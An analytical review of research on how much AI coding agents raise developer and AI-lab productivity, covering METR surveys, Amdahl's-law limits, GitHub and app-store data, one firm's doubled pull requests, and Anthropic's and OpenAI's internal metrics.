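| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, coding agents | Merged pull requests | 24% more | 1.24x |

Apart from the simple web server, every result in the table is below 1.5x. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that pooled 29 studies and found a moderate average gain, about a third of a standard deviation. The argument that AI already doubles or triples what people get done relies mainly on what they report and how they behave.

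### METR's survey of early 2026

METR's survey is one of the more detailed attempts to collect such reports. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them, an average of $200 each. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for seven months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

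METR distinguishes between how much less time tasks take with AI and how much more a person's work is worth to them, their team or their managers, taking into account any change in which tasks they do. It calls the second "value uplift" and considers it closer to what matters for AI research.

The survey asked about value in three ways. One question asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. A third asked for a fraction of the value, worded so that someone who would have needed two months should answer about one half.

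The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher, because people use AI for tasks that it makes much faster but that matter little. METR's example is an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, made up of 36 hours of normal work and 120 hours on the website. That is a speedup of 3.9x, but the academic's research may be worth hardly any more. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

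Asking about value in several ways let METR compare the answers, which correlated moderately. But answers to the months and fraction questions differed noticeably when they should have been about the same. METR also expected the question about copies to get the highest answers, since four people rarely get four times as much done as one, but the answers did not clearly follow that pattern.

METR also gave each response points for signs of carelessness or confusion, such as activities that added up to at least 150% of working time, or value and speed answers that pointed in opposite directions. It removed ten of the original 359 responses on this basis. About two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one warning, though most of METR's main results did not depend on how strict the cutoff was. These checks can't detect someone who overestimates by the same amount every time.

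Respondents also estimated their value uplift over time, with medians of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. They expected a smaller proportional rise in the coming year than they thought they had just experienced. The 2025 figure roughly matches the gain that developers in METR's first trial, held that spring, believed they were getting. METR takes such matches as a sign that the survey captures what people believe. But those developers were slower with AI, so the match is no evidence that either group was right.

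People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the gap between belief and measurement in METR's first trial, which may have made their answers more realistic or led them to overcorrect. AI may also suit their work less, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks it suits. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff were more realistic, in which case the other respondents' answers are probably too high.

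METR closely read seven responses from people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others, whose descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this showed greater speed or output, not greater value. The other two gave too little detail to judge. None of the seven provided good evidence of a tenfold gain in value. METR still thinks medians as high as the survey's are plausible, but suspects that people might give lower answers if they thought for longer.

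### What people would give up to keep AI

People's behavior may be more informative than their estimates. If someone turns down money to keep using a tool, the tool is probably worth at least that much to them. Developers who stayed out of METR's repeat trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI turned down $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves.

Suppose a developer named Priya has ten tasks to do anyway, each taking two hours by hand or 1.8 hours with AI. Doing five of them by hand would add one hour to an 18-hour workload, and METR would pay her $950 for all 19 hours. If she refuses because of the ban on AI, she must expect to lose much more than an hour, or strongly dislike working by hand.

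METR tried to measure this reluctance in a survey that asked people what they would give up to keep AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. If people's pay were proportional to the value of their work, someone with an uplift of 1.4x would lose about 29% of their income without AI, so the median answer fits the lower end of the value estimates.

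METR considers this evidence weak. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate respondents' salaries from their employer and location instead of asking for them. Answers varied enormously, and some people would supposedly pay more than their entire wage. Employees are also the wrong people to ask about the value of AI at work, because their employers receive most of it. METR suggests asking employers how much they would accept to lose access to AI. It also suggests asking workers about other tools for comparison, since many people might also give up a good deal of salary to keep the internet.

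Peng and colleagues collected a modest version of the same evidence in 2022. They asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about Copilot's release. People who had used it answered $27 on average, and people who had only seen the demonstration answered $17. Trying the tool seems to have made people value it more. The median participant earned $10,000 to $19,000 a year, so $27 was about 2% to 3% of that person's monthly pay.

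### Whether enjoyment, ease or habit explains it

People might cling to AI for reasons unrelated to getting more done, such as enjoyment. Kwa suggests that Anthropic's researchers might write code that adds nothing to their research partly because directing an AI to write software can be fun.

Not all users find that AI makes their work more pleasant. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, gave the same questionnaire to 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Most felt more productive both times, but the researchers also found that the experience of the work was getting worse, with engineers reporting more mental effort and trouble staying absorbed in a task. If they had used AI mainly because they enjoyed it, this should have put them off. But the survey covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had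 already given up on AI. It also didn't define productivity, so people could have meant very different things by it.

Reduced effort is harder to rule out. Balepur and colleagues found that students preferred agents because they were quick and easy to use, even though they knew they understood their code less well. Speed is a productivity gain, but ease benefits only the person doing the work, unless it leaves them with the energy to do more. Vella and Blincoe cite research in which developers were most willing to hand over tests and documentation, the jobs they enjoyed least. Someone in Priya's position might refuse $950 mainly to avoid those jobs, in which case AI would be valuable to her without making her faster.

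Habit and social pressure also affect who uses AI. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer would try Copilot CLI in a given week were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the wider group under the same senior manager already used it, and 82% higher if the engineer's own manager did. Colleagues may have passed on something useful, or managers may have made clear they expected people to use the tool, so adoption is weak evidence that an agent helps.

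Continued use of the tool is better evidence. The busiest coders had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it regularly for the first two weeks than engineers who had created no pull requests before the rollout. This is what one would expect if the tool helped people with a lot of code to write. But engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor were less likely to keep using the new tool, perhaps because they could return to one they already knew.

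More troublingly, AI may make people worse at working without it. Balepur and colleagues quizzed their students about the code they had just produced, and the agent users scored much lower. When the students had to extend that code without an agent, the agent users did slightly better overall because they had more complete code to start from. Once the researchers accounted for this, the agent users did worse.

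Suppose a job took a developer ten hours before she had AI and takes her eight with an agent. After a year she no longer knows the code well, and the same job would take her 13 hours by hand. She will refuse to work without AI because the job would take her five hours longer, even though the agent saves her only two hours compared with how she worked before. A trial that made her work by hand would also measure the five-hour difference. METR has proposed taking AI away from some survey respondents for a month, to give their answers real consequences, but this too would measure what people lose when they stop using AI, which may be more than they gained when they started.

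## The case that faster coding yields little more finished software

Most of the gains shown in experiments and company records are gains in coding. Before code is useful, people must also decide it is worth writing, check it, fit it into the rest of the program, release it and find users for it. Some economists and software researchers argue that AI has sped up coding far more than these other steps, so most of the time saved never turns into software that people use.

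Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in GitHub code up to 2024. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Coding agents have spread since then, so newer evidence matters more.

### Amdahl's law

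The argument extends a point the computer designer Gene Amdahl made in the 1960s, that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can divide among themselves. Similarly, speeding up one step of a job saves time only on that step. If coding takes a share p of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to take a feature from idea to users, and 40 of those hours are coding. If an agent makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes 10 hours and the other 60 hours don't change. The feature takes 70 hours, so the team is 1.43 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take 60 hours, so the team could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

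| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 4x as fast | Coding 10x as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18x | 1.22x | 1.25x |
| 40% | 1.43x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 70% | 2.11x | 2.70x | 3.33x |

These shares are illustrative, and the actual share depends on the job. The freelancers who wrote a web server for Peng's team did little except code, which may be why their gain was so large. An engineer at a big company may spend most of her week on other things.

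The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, which may not be true. If AI-written code is harder to check and the team's other 60 hours grow to 90, the whole gain disappears. If AI also helps with testing and review, the maximum speedup is higher. The formula also assumes that the team can spend the hours it saves on its next feature, which is difficult when different people do different steps. If a team's only reviewer can check 20 pull requests a week, the team will finish 20 whether its developers write 20 or 40.

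### From lines of code to releases

The most detailed test of this argument, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first line of code to the published program. It measures lines of code, files changed, commits (small bundles of changes saved together), pull requests, the number of projects each developer worked on, and releases (packaged versions that users can install).

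They compared three generations of tools: code suggestions in 2022, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the change about half a year after adoption.

| Output per developer | Code suggestions | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
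| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3x |

Commits rose by about 180% in total and releases by about 30%. These totals are sums of separate effects, measured in developers who took up code suggestions in 2022 and in others who took up agents in 2025. No single group was observed making the combined gains.

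GitHub doesn't record who uses AI, so Demirer and colleagues identified users in other ways. They counted someone as a Claude Code user from the day they first edited the instruction file that Claude Code reads, and identified Codex users by the names Codex gives its pull requests. For Copilot, they used Microsoft's internal records. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and had opened a pull request on the equivalent date one year earlier.

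The one-year gap deals with two problems. Developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, which would inflate the comparison group's output. Those who do avoid it may also be less active, which would make AI look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter's and each match's weekly output with that person's own average from the 11 weeks before adoption. If an adopter's commits rose by 125% and her match's by 10%, the estimated effect is 115 percentage points.

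People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI. Activity jumped after people bought a paid GitHub subscription, but the increase faded to nothing. After people adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, activity rose by a lasting 23%, though some of that may be a real gain in productivity. Even if all of the 23% were bias, it would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for supervised agents. Their 36% estimate for code suggestions is also not far from the 26% that Cui and colleagues found by experiment. The analysis can't separate the effect of AI tools from anything else that made developers in general busier in the course of 2025 than in the course of 2024.

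The percentages are also averages across people, and the people who coded least gained most. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. Weighting each quarter by how much it coded beforehand gives a rise in total commits of roughly 70%, not 109%. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which for Claude Code was 2,800 of 17,346 users. These developers were probably more active than the rest, so part of the drop in gains from commits to releases may come from comparing different groups. Demirer and colleagues report that the pattern holds at every level of earlier activity, which makes the difference between groups unlikely to explain most of the drop.

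They explain the drop with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. The model's elasticity of substitution measures how well extra code can replace human effort. If it is above 1, extra code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers, but if it is below 1, code and human effort have to grow together. The best fit to the 2022 data was 0.25, making extra code a very poor substitute in the model. With that estimate, even an unlimited supply of code raises releases by only about 9%, no more than code suggestions had already achieved.

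This ceiling is lower than Amdahl's, partly because the model holds human effort at each step fixed, so a developer who saves an hour of typing can't spend it on reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. The model also underestimates the effect of supervised agents on files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds, because these agents help with several steps, not only writing lines. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as the tools improve.

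### New apps without new users

Releases on GitHub don't show whether anyone wanted the software, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new Android apps stopped falling after years of decline. Little changed on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

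Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps was flat or falling. They measured use by downloads in the first three months, or by the number of ratings on Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

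The additional apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but have trouble getting noticed, because people's time and the top of the search results don't grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, but they argue that the figures rule out a large benefit to consumers, whether from new hits or from many small apps that each suit a few people. That seems too strong for the small apps, because someone who builds an app for her family or club may value it a lot even though it will get fewer than ten ratings.

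### A company that set out to double its output

The clearest evidence from inside a company comes from a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. No company employee took part in the analysis.

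Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09x rise. The company's own measure rose 2.31x. Both figures include the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the year. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46x at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

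Output rose by about 12% as soon as people started using the tools, and the rest of the gain, which was larger, grew with use. The researchers are less sure of this second part, because productive developers also use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

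He and colleagues also checked whether engineers had merely chased the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk pull requests, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. With AI use, new features per developer rose 2.1x and bug fixes 2.6x. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they can't say how many of those fixes were for old bugs and how many were for new AI-written code.

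Pull requests across the company rose 3.1x while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

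Pull requests that still got a careful human review took longer to merge. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 in 2026. Pull requests labeled as AI-written spent about 20% longer in review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues describe merge and revert rates as steady. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, did not become more common as a share of pull requests. But the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Both rates are also weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

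They call their result an upper envelope, meaning that most companies should expect less, because the company was young and keen on AI, put no limit on AI spending and had many recent projects. AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by a statistically insignificant 12% in code from before 2022, which fits the slowdown that METR measured on old and large projects. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

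The evidence from this company supports the argument only in part. Review became the bottleneck, as the argument predicts, but output still doubled because managers let AI do much of the checking. He and colleagues had no record of what the company released, so it is unknown whether customers got twice as much as before.

### Review, stability and upkeep elsewhere

Other projects have also merged a lot of AI-assisted code with little human checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Review was more common at the larger organizations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations with notable AI projects. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI. The rate for AI-written ones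 was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

Time saved by skipping review may be lost later. DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, tracks both delivery speed and stability, which depends on how often releases fail and need repair. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarizes the program's September 2025 report as finding that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. Earlier results had linked AI use to slower delivery. TechTarget reports that this link was gone by 2025, while the link to instability remained. Because DORA's 2025 report draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 developers, it can show that AI use and failed releases are correlated but not that one causes the other.

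*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), attributes much worse numbers to a 2026 DORA report, including 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents a month. These figures are weak evidence, because if both described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the faster delivery the post also describes.

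The evidence on maintainability is mixed. He and colleagues cite research in which AI tools made open-source code more complex, and a study by Xu and colleagues in which the extra output gave a shrinking group of experienced developers more maintenance work. But Borg and colleagues found that developers could extend AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code. Their experiment used one small web application, however, and the feared problems would build up over years in large systems.

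Results for whole companies come mostly from firms that sell products to software teams. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in the firm's own data, developers with AI assistants merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their organizations delivered no faster. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. CircleCI analyzed 28 million runs of its service, which builds and tests code automatically. According to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, the average team's throughput rose 59% in a year, but nearly all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams.

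### A lag or a limit

Defenders of large gains reply that companies need time to reorganize. Some of them compare AI to office computers, which spread from the 1970s to the 1990s but produced gains only after firms had changed how they worked and trained their staff. At the company they studied, output had doubled about nine months after a developer started using AI, though that estimate does not exclude the effects of all the other changes there. A study that stopped after a month or two would have missed most of the rise.

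It isn't clear that reorganization or practice caused the gains to grow. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, and whose gains jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of Copilot, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such growth. The researchers therefore credit the models more than learning, but they could not separate the two, because a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. If better models drive the gains, a company that waits for its staff to adapt to today's tools may see little further improvement.

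The measures of finished software also miss some of what developers produce. Demirer and colleagues had no data on programs that companies write for their own use, which they name as a limitation. A firm that automates its invoices, for example, will publish nothing on GitHub or in an app store. Release counts also miss changes to websites, which can be updated many times a day without a numbered release, and they don't rise when a team that releases once a month puts twice as much into each version. The 30% therefore probably understates the gain in what developers deliver, by an amount that nobody has measured.

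Better data could settle some of this. By Amdahl's law, if a team spends 40% of its time on coding and its finished output rises to more than 1.67 times its earlier level for a sustained period, with the same staff and hours, the other steps must have become faster too. Checking this requires a record of how the team divided its time before it had AI and a count of finished features from the company's own plans and release notes, neither of which He and colleagues had.

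Researchers could also follow teams that started at different times but use the same model. If there is a lag, the gap between merged code and released features should shrink in the teams that started earliest, and their review queues should get shorter. A gap that stayed the same after two years would suggest a limit. To separate the effect of experience from that of better models, He and colleagues recommend comparing several firms or introducing tools in stages. For apps, the simplest step is to wait, because three months is a short time for a new program to find users, and Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on agents. If the apps released in 2025 are still unused in 2027, slow discovery will be an unlikely explanation.

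## What AI laboratories report about their own work

Much of the code in an AI laboratory trains models, runs experiments and keeps computer clusters working. Nobody outside downloads it, so counts of releases and new apps miss it. The laboratories also use agents more heavily than most companies, so if faster coding speeds up work overall, the effect should appear there early.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI has sped up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the fullest argument. It reports that engineers there now give Claude a goal and let it decide how to reach it. Claude writes most of the company's code, and it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People are still much better at choosing goals. Anthropic thinks this matters less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's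 language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, a researcher who delegates everything else to it can direct far more work than before.

In September 2026 OpenAI made the narrower claim that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company believes that agents are speeding up its research, but warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the figures it publishes, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

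### The share of code that AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google has since reported shares of half and then three quarters. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the release of Claude Code in February 2025.

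Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production code that it can attribute to Claude from its records. The company considers the figure conservative because the records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also covers scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the leaders' 90% in the headline of its report on the article.

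As the percentage of code written by AI rises, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code rises faster. At 25%, AI writes one line for every three that people write. At 75%, it writes three lines for every one, so the ratio is nine times as high. Anthropic's two figures, 80% and 90%, correspond to ratios of four and nine, so the ratio more than doubles between them.

None of this shows how much time anyone saved. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand gets an agent, which adds 300 lines of extra tests and charts while she still writes her own 100. AI now writes 75% of her code, but her original work takes as long as before. Redwood Research made a similar point, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

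The share of lines written by AI can also understate AI's help. An engineer might spend a morning with Claude finding the cause of a crash, then fix it by changing one line herself. This share is therefore good evidence that engineers rely on AI to write code, but weak evidence of how much faster they work.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

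The company gives two baselines for its eightfold figure. The introduction to its article compares 2026 with 2021–2025, and the main text compares it with 2024. These can't both be exactly right, since output was already rising in 2025. If output was 1 in each year to 2024 and averaged 2 in 2025, the five-year average would be 1.2, and eight times that would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The difference is too small to change the overall picture, but the flat years before 2025 are the better baseline for calculations.

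If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much code as she merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they used to. Much of that 20% is probably automatically generated code or work by Claude that the records missed, so the leaders' figure of 90% may be more accurate.

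Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct reason to pad their code, but AI can write wordier code without anyone intending it. Kwa estimates that the eightfold rise corresponds to a researcher uplift of only about 2.8x.

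Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic probably did not save four years of labor, because it would be unlikely to assign someone to the job for that long. The fixes helped customers, but the time estimate doesn't measure how much.

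Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the firm He and colleagues studied. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. These opinions come from Anthropic's own employees, and the company gives no measure of how hard the code is to maintain.

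### What staff reported in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews, and published the results that December. On average, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%. They said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Most thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

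These answers have the weaknesses of any self-report, and respondents had to recall their productivity gain from a year earlier and imagine working without AI now. The staff also made the product they were rating. Even so, their average of 1.5x was lower than the 3x that METR's respondents reported the following spring and the roughly 4x that Anthropic's own research staff reported in a March 2026 poll.

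Usage records from the same months don't depend on memory. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions could mean Claude needed less correction, or people had grown used to it and checked less. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second, because users who check less also notice fewer failures.

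### Tests on research tasks

With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test that resembles one small part of AI research. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

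The possible speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating 52x as a gain in real training. The fair comparisons are between models, and between models and the researcher, on the same code. These show a large improvement, though the multiples exaggerate it somewhat, since a 3x speedup already removes 67% of the running time, while 4x removes 75% and 52x removes 98%. The test also suits AI unusually well, because the goal is fixed and a timer immediately shows whether an idea worked.

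In a second experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom and asked them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings, reached 97%.

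However, the agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, while two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This last problem matters most for the claim about research, because a team that had to produce something useful for the company would still have had work to do after the agents reached 97%.

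To test its models' research judgment, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Across 129 such moments, the model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

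Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had done badly, so the test favors the model. The company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won about 20% of the time. If a researcher's week contained equal numbers of both kinds, a model with these scores would beat her about 42% of the time. The real mix is unknown, and she can't tell in advance which kind a moment is. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64%, because every model was tested on the same moments.

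Anthropic also has Claude judge whether ordinary coding sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such task, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that had been crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. Anthropic notes that the success rate can shift in the short term when the mix of work people give Claude changes.

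OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide whether agents succeeded at tasks that its researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose in most of these groups between January and July 2026. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, so the true rates would be lower if those cases were more often failures or more common on long tasks.

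The same records show that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has built a research intern, which is supposed to handle tasks of a few days. People probably had to intervene more often in these longer tasks, since OpenAI finds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The system can need this help and still meet OpenAI's definition, which requires only that it work "under human direction", but an intern that needs so much direction saves a supervisor less time than the word may suggest.

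### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The ratio shows how far the organization has gone in leaving agents to run. OpenAI does not convert it into output, and it does not mean that agents do the work of 3.1 extra researchers. One agent that runs day and night logs three agent-workdays in 24 hours, whatever it achieves. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours reaches 3.1, even if some of them try the same problem in different ways and she throws most of the results away. But an agent can write in minutes what would take a person all day, so an agent-workday might also produce much more than a human one.

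By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices it charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures cover everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Over a month of 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600, about 15 times what the firm studied by He and colleagues spent per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, so its staff have less reason to ask whether each run is worth the money.

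OpenAI also counts experiments, which are closer to research than code is. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that period, and people with more computing power run more experiments. OpenAI acknowledges this, and says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

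OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced into the six task groups in Epoch AI's list. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. It has grown since, as have technical help and the monitoring of running experiments. High-level planning is still a minimal share. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, but the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

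OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in an internal channel for help with experiments that won't run. Several teams that held office hours for such problems saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. This is one of OpenAI's less prominent findings, but it may be among its best, because it doesn't rely on estimates or counts of lines of code, and waiting for a colleague's help is a real delay in research. Better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, so the agents may account for only part of the decline.

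### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development instead of one activity. Its scale for "automation level" comes from Epoch AI, and Anthropic labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
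| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of it and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Globaia, whose website charts trends in AI, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Each month, Anthropic rated how much of the work Claude did, largely by having Claude make the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) calls the resulting index a prototype and reports that Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages. The index may therefore not fully capture work that leaves little written trace,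 such as thinking through a problem or discussing it in person.

The chart begins in August 2025, when most of the work was at AL2. The share at AL4 was under 1% in February 2026 and then rose quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Share of work that Claude "leads" |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by August, and that no measured area had reached AL5. That month, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

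Claude led about a quarter of the work, but people still supervised it, and the scale doesn't measure time. Ruth, the invented researcher who spent half of her 40-hour week on ten pull requests, might have an agent that leads all ten. If the agent cut her time on each from two hours to 30 minutes, an experiment would take her 25 hours instead of 40, and she could work 1.6 times as fast. If she had to spend 90 minutes checking each one, the experiment would take 35 hours, and she could work only 1.14 times as fast. A rater would put the pull requests at AL4 in both cases.

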